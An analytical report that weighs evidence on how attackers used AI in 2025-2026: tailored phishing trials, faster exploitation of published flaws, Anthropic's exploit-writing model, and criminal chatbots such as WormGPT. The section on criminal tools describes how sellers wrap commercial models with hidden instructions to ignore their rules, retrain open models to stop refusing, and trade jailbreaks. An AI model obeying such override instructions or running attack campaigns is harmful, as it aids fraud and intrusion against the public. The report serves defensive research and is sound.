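If the profit estimate used these click rates, 10.4% for tailored emails and 4.1% for generic ones, and kept its other assumptions, 1,000 tailored emails would earn about $190 and 1,000 generic ones about $120. Most of the extra profit estimated for tailoring therefore depends on the 2024 study's high click rates.

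More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Employees with short profiles clicked 12.7% of the time and those with medium-length profiles 12.1%, but those with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time, barely more than similar people who received generic emails. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details that make an email convincing, but the differences they measured in the text are slight. Alternatively, prominent academics may receive more unsolicited invitations and ignore them.

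*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, reports similar evidence from a trial at a professional services firm. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. Both did better than generic emails, but the generic figures came from earlier campaigns, so other changes at the firm may have contributed to the difference.

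Personal detail seems to matter more in studies where people only rate emails than in click trials. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares real phishing emails with ones that AI wrote from public social media posts. Participants found the AI emails more realistic and less suspicious, especially the more personal ones. But the click trials are better evidence of what works, because rating an email in a study is different from receiving it in a crowded inbox.

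### From clicks to break-ins

None of these experiments measured actual break-ins. After a click, a real attacker still has to get the victim to enter a password, open a file or approve a login, and security software may stop any of these. Tailoring the message could help with these steps too, but the victim could also become suspicious once the fake page opens. The 2.35% in the profit estimate is a guess from marketing and could be far too high or too low.

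Evidence on real break-ins comes largely from companies that sell protection against them. Each company draws on its own customers and counts in its own way, and their figures differ widely. Czybik and colleagues cite a claim by Barracuda Networks, an email security company, that spear-phishing accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but 66% of data breaches. Microsoft found that 28% of the breaches it investigated started with phishing or any other form of social engineering.

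Microsoft also reports that a newer technique called ClickFix accounted for 47% of initial access in the attacks its Defender Experts team handled, overtaking ordinary phishing at 35%. In ClickFix, a fake pop-up or support message persuades people to copy a command and run it on their own computers. The same message can work on anyone, so attackers do not need to research their victims.

### Could people recognise AI-written messages?

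CTAC's analysts write that AI-written messages became much harder to recognise during 2025, but the experiments suggest that the change came earlier, at least in English. Heiding and colleagues reviewed their AI emails from 2024 and would have left 71% unchanged and made only minor wording changes to another 25%. Three-quarters of a set of AI emails from 2023 had needed changes to be credible or relevant. The researchers were judging their own tool, but the participants also trusted the language and layout of the AI emails as much as those of the experts' email.

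The analysts could still be right about messages in Lithuanian, or about criminals who used weaker models. But their impression is biased, because people notice only the AI-written messages that are bad. The good ones pass for human work, and may have done so in January 2025 as well as in December. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would mix AI messages from both dates with human ones and ask people to tell them apart.

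Other warning signs, such as urgency, may be fading too. Nineteen of the people who clicked in the German trial completed a survey, and those who had received a tailored email reported little pressure to click. Many people have learned to distrust urgent demands, which a polite invitation doesn't make. This is only weak evidence because so few people replied.

Software does not solve the problem either. AI-text detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa, and even a correct result would not reveal much, since many honest people now write their emails with AI. The German university's commercial spam filter flagged one of 3,949 test emails.

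Heiding and colleagues had more success when they asked a language model whether emails looked suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to establish the false alarm rate, which could be as high as 15%, too high for an office email filter. The model also caught only 81% of the everyday phishing emails, although it caught all nine that experts had written.

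### Phone calls and the Salesforce thefts

All the click trials used email, but AI can also imitate voices. Voice-cloning software can use a recording of someone to produce new sentences that sound like that person, and a fraudster can use them in a call. CTAC's analysts pass on the FBI's warning about such imitations but give no number of cases, and Heiding and Lermen list voice among the channels they did not test. A cloned voice is most useful when it imitates someone the victim knows, such as a grandchild or a chief executive.

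The callers in the 2025 Salesforce thefts had less need for a cloned voice, because IT workers do not expect to recognise the voice of a stranger who calls with a technical problem. According to the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania, the group ShinyHunters claimed the thefts and listed 91 organisations as victims, including Google and Air France-KLM. The list came from the attackers, who had a reason to exaggerate it.

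The thefts relied on OAuth, which lets an online service give a program access to a user's data without giving it the password. When the worker entered the caller's eight-digit code, Salesforce connected the attackers' program to the company's account. The program could then read whatever that worker was allowed to read. The attackers did not have to steal a password or find a flaw in Salesforce's software.

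According to CTAC, other attackers in 2025 reached company data in the cloud through badly configured connections and flaws in add-on programs. Microsoft describes device code phishing, a similar trick with login codes in which the attacker usually makes contact through a messaging app. In the twelve months Microsoft reviewed, 93% of the cases it saw came in the second half. It attributes the method's success to persuasion outside email and the use of genuine codes, which phishing filters often miss.

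The attackers may have used AI to choose whom to call or to sort through the stolen records, but the CTAC report does not mention any such use, and the method would have worked without AI. The report lists the case among the most notorious events of the year, which fits poorly with its emphasis on AI.

The economics of the thefts also differ from those of mass phishing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that each victim of mass phishing is worth $136, so an attacker earns more mainly by reaching more people cheaply. In the Salesforce case, one employee's approval could expose a whole company's customer records. With so much to gain from each call, attackers could justify doing the research and the talking themselves.

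## Does AI speed up attacks on software flaws?

AI can shorten the work of turning a newly published flaw into an attack, and attackers exploited more flaws soon after disclosure in 2026 than in 2025. However, little direct evidence links AI to that increase. CTAC's analysts say AI speeds up this work, but they do not credit it in either of their main cases, React2Shell and ToolShell, and they document no case in which AI sped up an attack on a software flaw.

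### The race after disclosure

Software makers usually announce a flaw by publishing a notice and a fix. The flaw also gets a numbered record in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). This information helps customers protect themselves, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw.

Attackers compare the old version of a program with the fixed one, because the lines that changed point to the flaw. They write an exploit, test it on their own copy of the program and scan the internet for machines that still run the old version. Meanwhile, defenders have to find out which of their machines use the software, check that the fix won't break anything and install it, often at a time when they can interrupt the service.

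A language model can help attackers read the notice, interpret the changed code, draft an exploit and correct it after a failed test. It can also adapt a working exploit to other versions of the program. It helps less with scanning, which ordinary programs already do quickly.

The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports that Linus Torvalds, the lead developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), said kernel developers used to fix a flaw quietly and most of the time nobody worked out what it was. More recently, someone published a blog post on the implications of a fix within three hours. The article links this to AI, but the example involves people seeking attention for their research, not an attack.

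Attackers can also build on a proof of concept, which is code that security researchers often publish to demonstrate a flaw. The security company Tenable studied 1,665 flaws in 2025 and found that 56% had a public proof of concept in less than seven days. Not all of this code is ready to use in an attack, but it saves attackers time whether or not they use AI.

### React2Shell, ToolShell and edge devices

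React2Shell is a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. React's developers disclosed it on 3 December 2025, with the highest possible severity score of 10. A vulnerable server turned data from visitors into program objects without checking it properly, so an attacker could run commands on the server by sending it a single web request. According to the National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania, attackers tried to exploit the flaw within hours and quickly added it to their scans.

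That speed is not evidence that the attackers used AI. CTAC's analysts call the exploit "quite easy", and the attack needs only one request, so there was little to write. Skilled people could have done it in hours without AI, though some may have used it.

ToolShell is an attack on Microsoft SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. Attackers combined two zero-days, which became public on 20 July 2025, with two flaws that were already known. This let them bypass the login and an earlier fix, then take full control of the server. CTAC's analysts write that attacks followed within hours of a proof of concept's release.

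Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups used ToolShell as a zero-day and three more used it after Microsoft released fixes. One group seeking money installed ransomware. The first two groups already had an exploit before the fixes came out, so a faster way of reading Microsoft's notice would not have helped them.

CTAC's analysts focus mostly on edge devices. The group RedNovember targeted equipment from SonicWall, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Ivanti during 2025. In December, Fortinet disclosed flaws that let attackers bypass the login on several of its products if the owner had turned on Fortinet's cloud sign-in.

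Attackers can also learn about flaws before they are disclosed by stealing information from the software's maker. Intruders had access for at least a year to the systems of F5, which makes the BIG-IP devices that distribute traffic to large websites, and stole source code and details of undisclosed flaws. CTAC's analysts suspect a Chinese state-backed group. F5 then released fixes for 44 flaws, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered agencies to patch or disconnect the devices. The analysts do not mention AI in this case either.

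*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident response business Mandiant, explains that edge devices attract spies partly because they usually lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers. According to Google, these devices accounted for only 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026. That may understate their importance, since each captured device can give attackers access to a whole network.

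### How long would a slow patch leave a server exposed?

React2Shell shows how much the defenders' own schedule matters. The table assumes that attacks began 12 hours after disclosure, because CTAC's analysts say only "within hours". The last column shows what would have happened if attackers had needed a week.

| Time taken to install the fix | Fixed on | Exposure if attacks start after 12 hours | Exposure if attacks start after 7 days |
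|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 December | 2.5 days | none |
| 14 days | 17 December | 13.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2 January | 29.5 days | 23 days |
| 43 days | 15 January | 42.5 days | 36 days |

The 43 days in the last row is a real average from the *Data Breach Investigations Report* by the telecoms company Verizon. The average was 32 days a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

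Faster attacks increase exposure proportionally more for organisations that patch fairly quickly. If attacks start after 12 hours instead of a week, exposure nearly doubles for an organisation that takes 14 days to patch. It rises by less than a fifth for one that takes 43 days, because most of that organisation's exposure comes from its own delay.

The 14-day and 30-day rows are worst cases for an organisation that installs updates in fixed rounds. If a flaw appears at a random point between rounds, the average wait is 7 or 15 days. Companies such as Cloudflare also quickly added rules to block the malicious requests, which protected some servers before their owners patched them. No patch schedule could have fully protected SharePoint servers from ToolShell, because attackers were using it before a fix existed.

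### Where the 32.1% figure comes from

CTAC's analysts write that 32.1% of vulnerabilities in 2025 were "reportedly exploited on or before their public disclosure", citing VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Garrity's *State of Exploitation*, VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2025, gives the figure as a share of the 432 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months, not of all flaws.

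Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* counts 23,667 flaws published in the same half-year. The 32.1% figure for flaws exploited by the day of disclosure represents about 139 flaws, or 0.6% of those published. By comparison, 32.1% of all published flaws would be about 7,600.

The figure is also higher because VulnCheck itself assigned CVE numbers to at least 32 flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Such flaws automatically count as exploited on or before disclosure. Without those 32, the share would be about 27%.

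The increase did not last either. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* puts the share for all of 2025 at 28.96% of 884 flaws. In the first half of 2026 it fell to 23.43% of 495, almost the same as the 23.6% he reported for 2024.

This is a poor measure of the kind of help CTAC's analysts describe, because attackers who exploit a flaw before its disclosure have no notice or fix for AI to help them read. AI could have helped them find the flaw.

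### Are attackers getting faster?

Google and Mandiant put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and at −7 days in the latest edition of *M-Trends*, which covers 2025. According to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), the negative number means that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a fix exists.

A few long-running zero-days can pull an average like this well below the figure for a typical flaw. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws five days after the fix and a fourth 43 days before it. The average is −7 days, although three of the four attacks came after the fix. A more negative average may therefore mean that attackers used more zero-days, or kept them secret for longer, without getting any faster at exploiting published flaws.

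VulnCheck uses the median and gets a very different result. Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These figures are so much higher than Mandiant's partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers began to use years after publication. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows what changed:

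| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the total. Garrity also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, and concludes that early exploitation is not accelerating.

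But within that total, attackers exploited 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication in six months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. They could study the notice and the fix for these flaws first, so help from AI should show up in this group. The numbers are small, and they depend on when someone noticed the exploitation, which can be long after it began.

Google's data show a similar trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with 2025. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month, up from 10.5, while zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11. The number of flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure therefore rose from two or three a month to about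 seven.

Zero-days show no comparable trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2026 comes from August, which had 22, compared with an average of between nine and ten in the other seven months. One month is not enough to tell whether attackers have started finding many more flaws themselves.

Google's researchers suggest that AI may be a reason attackers are exploiting published flaws faster. They write that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to have AI tools analyse fixes and proofs of concept than to discover new zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes this sentence under a headline that says AI "fuels exploitation", which presents the possibility as a finding.

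There are other explanations for the rise in exploitation. Attackers had more serious flaws to choose from in 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number Google rated high-risk grew from 131 in January to 350 in August. The rise had also begun earlier. Rapid7, another security company, recorded attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

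Verizon's 2026 report found that 31% of actual breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, up from 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploiting flaws was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19-year history, ahead of stolen passwords. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they include ToolShell but not React2Shell or anything from 2026.

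Verizon's researchers think slow patching contributed more to the increase than AI did, although they expect new models to worsen the problem, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, attributes the 31% to AI-assisted attacks, but the text correctly describes it as the share of breaches that involved software flaws.

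CTAC's analysts relied on the previous edition of Verizon's report, which found that "system intrusion" had grown from 36% to 53% of breaches. They present this as a 2025 trend, but if that edition followed the same schedule as the newer one, its data end in October 2024. System intrusion is also a broader category than exploiting flaws, so the newer figures support the analysts' argument better than the ones they cited.

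### What can AI models do?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws on its own. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The model also wrote difficult exploits. One combined four flaws in a web browser to break out of both layers of isolation that should confine a web page. Others gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, and another ran code remotely on a file server running the FreeBSD operating system. These are much harder than exploiting React2Shell, which required only a single request. A model that can exploit previously unknown flaws should also be able to work from a published fix, which shows where the flaw is.

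These examples come from Anthropic's description of its own product, and they show the model's best results without showing how often it failed. They are also limited evidence of what criminals could do at the time, because Anthropic had not released the model to the public. According to Epoch AI (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both began using their strongest models to secure important software before malicious users could get similar ones.

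Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the hype about this work. Anthropic said its programme, Project Glasswing, had produced 23,019 findings, but by his count only 126 had become published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws. However, a finding may not become public until the software's maker has confirmed and fixed it, so the gap between findings and records could reflect slow repairs as well as false alarms. Attackers should also exploit few of the flaws if the programme gets them fixed first.

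Garrity also compiled 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, including Anthropic's. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws published in that half-year. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI helps vulnerability research more than exploitation. The 1.3% only weakly supports this view because it measures the share of AI-found flaws that attackers exploited, not how many exploits they wrote with AI.

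AI-found flaws may be more useful to attackers on average. Google found that 50% of them allowed remote code execution, which means running commands on a machine from elsewhere, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of them medium-risk, twice the share among other flaws, and about 3% of each group above medium. Google thinks these differences are largely because researchers pointed their AI agents at critical systems.

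Attackers can benefit from other people's AI, as two cases show. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. The company Theori used its AI tool to find Copy Fail, a flaw that lets someone with limited access to a Linux machine take full control of it. Theori published exploit code along with its announcement, and CISA later listed the flaw as one that attackers were using, CyberScoop reported. It is not known whether the attackers in either case used AI themselves.

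### Why did disclosures double?

Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Many of them had existed for years before anyone found them, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as insecure. It also does not mean that attacks doubled.

Much of the rise in reported serious flaws probably comes from defenders using AI to search for them. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high-severity and critical flaws from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, which uses official records from twenty large vendors, shows that high-severity disclosures rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 a year later. The timing fits the start of large-scale searches with new models.

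Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* says known flaws per Linux kernel release rose from around 500 to about 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2, and attributes the increase partly to AI's speed. According to TechSpot, reports to the developers rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and the vast majority of the published flaws are low-priority or affect obsolete parts of the kernel.

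The Linux project assigns CVE numbers automatically, which also inflates the total. Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI прискорює ескалацію кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian article on Google's report, says about 5,000 of the records concerned the Linux kernel. That is too few to explain the doubling, because July and August alone had about 11,100 more disclosures than two months at January's level.

Other causes were increasing the number of reported flaws before the new models arrived. Greig cites CISA figures showing that submissions to the main US vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic's announcement, submissions were a third higher than a year earlier. AI products also added flaws, but Google counted only slightly more than 1,500 of these in 2026, compared with more than 67,000 new CVE records by September.

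The flaws publicly credited to AI are also too few to explain the growth in published flaws. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the first half of 2026, roughly 11,000 more than in the previous six months. Garrity's 1,061 AI-found flaws equal about a tenth of that increase. AI's real share is probably higher, since Google says public data undercounts its discoveries, but nobody has measured it.

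Even if defenders find most of these flaws, attackers can gain in the short term because every disclosure gives organisations another fix to install. Organisations were already falling behind before the surge of 2026, according to Verizon's data. Torvalds said in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to make software much harder to exploit eventually but warns of a risky period until then.

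### Which attackers have used AI to write exploits?

The clearest known case is from May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that it had, for the first time, identified attackers with a zero-day exploit it believed they had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page.

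The exploit may never have worked as intended. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mistakes by the criminals probably interfered with its use, and Google told the tool's maker about the flaw so it could release a fix. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, which is slightly stronger than Google's wording.

Google had high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence included an invented severity score in the code, detailed help text and unusually tidy formatting. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked AI to write the code.

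The case also involves a zero-day, whereas CTAC's analysts describe attackers exploiting published flaws faster. AI help with published flaws would be harder to detect, because many people write exploits for the same flaw and an attacker who used AI only to understand a fix would leave no trace of it in the finished code. Known cases are therefore a minimum, and the gap between what models can do and what attackers have done with them may be smaller than it looks.

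## How do criminals and state-backed groups use AI?

Criminals and state-backed hackers mostly use the same AI models as everyone else, and they use them for research, writing and ordinary programming. The criminal tools CTAC's analysts name, such as WormGPT and KawaiiGPT, are probably existing models with their safeguards removed or bypassed. On criminal forums, skilled people report that AI saves them time, while beginners get little from it.

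### What is inside WormGPT and KawaiiGPT?

Much of CTAC's account of these tools comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. The original WormGPT appeared in July 2023. Its developer advertised it on Hack Forums as an "uncensored" alternative to mainstream chatbots, but soon shut it down because of bad publicity. Other sellers have since reused the name.

A seller began advertising WormGPT 4 around 27 September 2025, at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal AI services, lists the original WormGPT at €109 a month, so the price has more than halved. Lifetime access costs less than five monthly payments, which suggests the sellers don't expect customers to stay long.

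WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT have few users. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. KawaiiGPT, which is free, had just over 500 registered users by its developer's count, and its channel had 180 members in early November 2025. Some of these people were probably journalists and security researchers.

Unit 42 tested both tools. WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline and a working script that encrypts the PDF files on a Windows computer. KawaiiGPT wrote a fake bank email and simple programs for moving between computers and stealing emails. Unit 42 concludes that such tools let novices do what once required knowledgeable hackers. The tests don't establish that, because a ransomware attacker also has to get into a network, take control of its important machines and avoid its security software. Unit 42 cites adverts and user numbers, rather than attacks, as evidence that criminals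 use the tools.

A seller can offer a criminal chatbot without building a model. The easiest way is to pay for access to a commercial model and set up a website or Telegram bot that sends it each customer's question along with hidden instructions to ignore its usual rules. Another way is to download an open-weight model and train it further until it stops refusing. Training a new model from scratch takes far more money and expertise. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, judge that essentially nobody in the criminal underground could develop one as good as the leading companies' models.

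When researchers have traced such products, they have found that they run on existing models. *Malla* links 198 projects from 2023 to five such models. Two later WormGPT variants were advertised on the criminal site BreachForums. The security firm Cato Networks found that they ran on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025).

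The original WormGPT reportedly used GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model. Its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware and phishing templates. Hughes and colleagues quote the unnamed makers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot as admitting that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. These were probably WormGPT's makers, because they also said they used GPT-J 6B.

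The sellers of WormGPT 4 won't say what their product runs on. KawaiiGPT's developer claims to have built a custom model, but one of the developer's updates to users mentions work involving Grok and Claude. This suggests that KawaiiGPT relies on other companies' models, but doesn't prove it.

### Do open models have safeguards?

CTAC's analysts claim that open models have no safeguards by design, which is true of only some, including GPT-J 6B. A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, and GPT-J's developers published it in roughly that state. But developers train many other open models to refuse harmful requests.

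Criminals' behaviour shows that these refusals exist. Forum members trade jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, for models they run on their own computers. They wouldn't need jailbreaks if the models never refused. A jailbreak for a downloaded model also keeps working, because the developer can't change a copy on someone else's machine.

The safeguards are still weak because users can remove them by retraining the model. Hughes and colleagues describe LoRA, a cheap way to retrain models on consumer hardware. The developer also can't read users' requests or suspend their accounts, which a company can do when people use a model through its website. Even on those websites, some people get help by lying about why they want it.

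### What do criminals tell each other about AI?

Hughes and colleagues carried out the largest study of criminals' own discussions. They ran a keyword search on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

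Of the 3,203 threads, 600 were drawn at random, half of them spread across topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted programming. About a fifth of its picks were irrelevant, and the rest made AI-assisted programming look much more common than it was in the random samples.

The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used criminal chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. Most threads about these chatbots consisted of speculation and requests for free access, and interest fell after early 2024. Forum members also already share and sell ready-made scripts, which are a simpler option for beginners.

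Experienced programmers were more positive. They saved time on routine code, though often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. They warned that users need to know enough to spot the model's mistakes, and some worried that relying on AI would erode their skills. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

AI had more effect on low-profit schemes that already depended on volume. People used it to fill ad-funded websites with text, write e-books and run social media bots. Romance scammers used it to handle more conversations at once or to make a small number of them more convincing, but some complained that they were losing victims to romantic chatbots.

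Mainstream models' safeguards hindered forum members, who complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards don't stop determined people but add enough cost and effort to limit large-scale misuse.

The researchers later added threads up to 10 July 2026. By then forum members had widely adopted Claude for programming, as ordinary software companies had. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Others announced projects they had finished with AI, then found they couldn't make money from them.

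A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, an English-language dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms. Of the 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026, only 1,102 (0.30%) mention AI.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
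| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud methods and refund fraud | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fake identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions of AI rose from one or two a month before ChatGPT's release to nearly 30 a month afterwards. But about 99% of the posts and comments in the hacking community don't mention AI, so Sundriyal and colleagues exaggerate when they write that it "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge. ChatGPT came up 375 times, more than three times as often as WormGPT and four similar products combined.

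Both studies are consistent with the remark by CTAC's analysts that AI-driven cybercrime was active in 2025 but "not as much as predicted". The studies cover almost all of that year, and neither research team sells security products.

But forum posts are an incomplete record. Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, so successful gangs may discuss their methods elsewhere. The researchers argue that if AI tools worked well, someone would be selling them on these forums. That argument is good for malware but weaker for phishing emails, because an ordinary chatbot can write those, so there is no special tool to sell. A fraudster who uses ChatGPT every day may also never mention it in a post.

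Victims' complaints suggest that AI plays a larger role in fraud than the forums alone would indicate. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. Victims can't always tell whether a fraudster used AI, so some may report it wrongly and others may miss it.

### How do state-backed groups use it?

Google reports regularly on how state-backed hackers use its Gemini models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, when attackers used AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware faster.

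North Korean groups have used AI for both planning and technical work. One group used it to gather information about job roles and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies, CyberScoop reported. Another asked Gemini for technical help "multiple days a week", including when its members got stuck during an operation.

Iranian and Chinese groups used AI to learn about people. Iran's APT42 searched for official email addresses and researched potential business partners to approach targets with a believable story, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the Chinese group Temp.HEX compiled information on individuals in Pakistan.

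By May 2026, Google's researchers were also seeing more technical uses of AI. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that groups linked to China and North Korea showed significant interest in using it to find software flaws and write exploits, and that attackers worked with specialised collections of vulnerability data.

Russia is Lithuania's main concern, and Google includes Russian groups among those using AI. But CTAC's analysts don't mention AI in their account of Russian espionage. They write that phishing by Gamaredon, a Russian group that targets Ukraine, was "notably less sophisticated" in 2025 than in earlier years, so they saw no improvement from any AI the group may have used to write its messages.

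In most of these cases, AI does work that a hacker could do with a search engine and a dictionary. ITPro quotes Google as calling AI models "essential tools" for state-backed groups, while CyberScoop, covering the same research, describes Gemini as "one tool among many". CyberScoop's description fits the published examples better, since in most of them AI helped with one part of an operation. The main exception is Anthropic's account of Chinese hackers who had Claude run most of an espionage campaign.

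### Two North Korean job schemes

CTAC's analysts describe two North Korean schemes in a single paragraph and partly conflate them. Hackers pretend to be employers in one scheme, and North Koreans pretend to be ordinary job applicants in the other.

Hackers posing as employers sent job offers with a malicious PDF to staff at European drone makers. The analysts link the campaign to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, and to its long-running Operation DreamJob. The hackers wanted information about drones that Ukraine uses in the war, and their malware could collect manufacturing data from an employee's computer.

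It is unclear whether the hackers used AI against the drone makers. In their summary, the analysts present North Korea's campaigns against European defence companies and governments as an example of AI-assisted deception combined with attacks on edge devices, but they mention neither in their fuller account of the drone case. AI could have helped the hackers choose which employees to target and write the job offers, and salary research like that in Google's report would make an offer more believable.

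In the other scheme, North Koreans apply for remote IT jobs at foreign companies while hiding who they are. If a company hires them, their wages help fund the North Korean government. The analysts write that the scheme began in South Korea and then reached the United States. It requires no malware because the employer gives the worker a salary and access to its systems. The worker could also use that access to steal data.

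Here the analysts do mention AI, but they refer to "AI-curated phishing emails", which is odd because a job applicant needs a convincing application, not a phishing email. AI could write the CV and cover letter, translate messages from colleagues, and help with the programming, which could let a weak programmer keep the job. An AI company would struggle to notice this misuse because honest applicants and employees ask for the same help.

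The schemes therefore require different precautions. A drone maker has to stop its staff from opening malicious files, while a company that hires remotely has to verify its applicants' identities.

### Do novices or skilled teams gain more?

So far, AI seems to have helped skilled attackers more than novices. A skilled team knows what it wants, can divide the work into small tasks and notices when an answer is wrong. A novice may get a plausible script in seconds but not know why it fails, or what to do next if it works.

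How much a skilled team gains from AI depends on which tasks take up its time. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours, including 20 for programming and 40 for researching targets. If AI halves the programming time, the operation still takes 90 hours. If AI also cuts the research to 10 hours, the total falls to 60. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming is a fairly small part of most cybercrime, so faster programming alone wouldn't change much.

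Google's researchers described larger gains for weaker groups in a September report, which Townsend (2026) covered in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. According to CyberInsider, one criminal in the report used AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. But attackers with few resources may still be skilled. An expert with little money could benefit greatly from such agents, while a beginner might not know how to direct them.

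The forum study and Google's reports also cover different people. Hughes and colleagues read posts by ordinary forum members, including many who never carry out a serious attack. Google's researchers look for dangerous attackers and see those who got far enough to attract attention. Both accounts could be right if a few capable criminals gained a lot in 2026 while most forum members gained little.

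### What AI companies can't see

An AI company can study misuse in detail because it can read what attackers ask its models. But it can't see what they ask other companies' models. A group that appears only in Google's report, for example, may also use Claude or ChatGPT. American companies also can't directly see how hackers use Chinese services.

Google's reports also draw on break-ins that its Mandiant business investigates. Those cases can show what attackers did with AI, whereas a conversation with Gemini may show only what they hoped to do.

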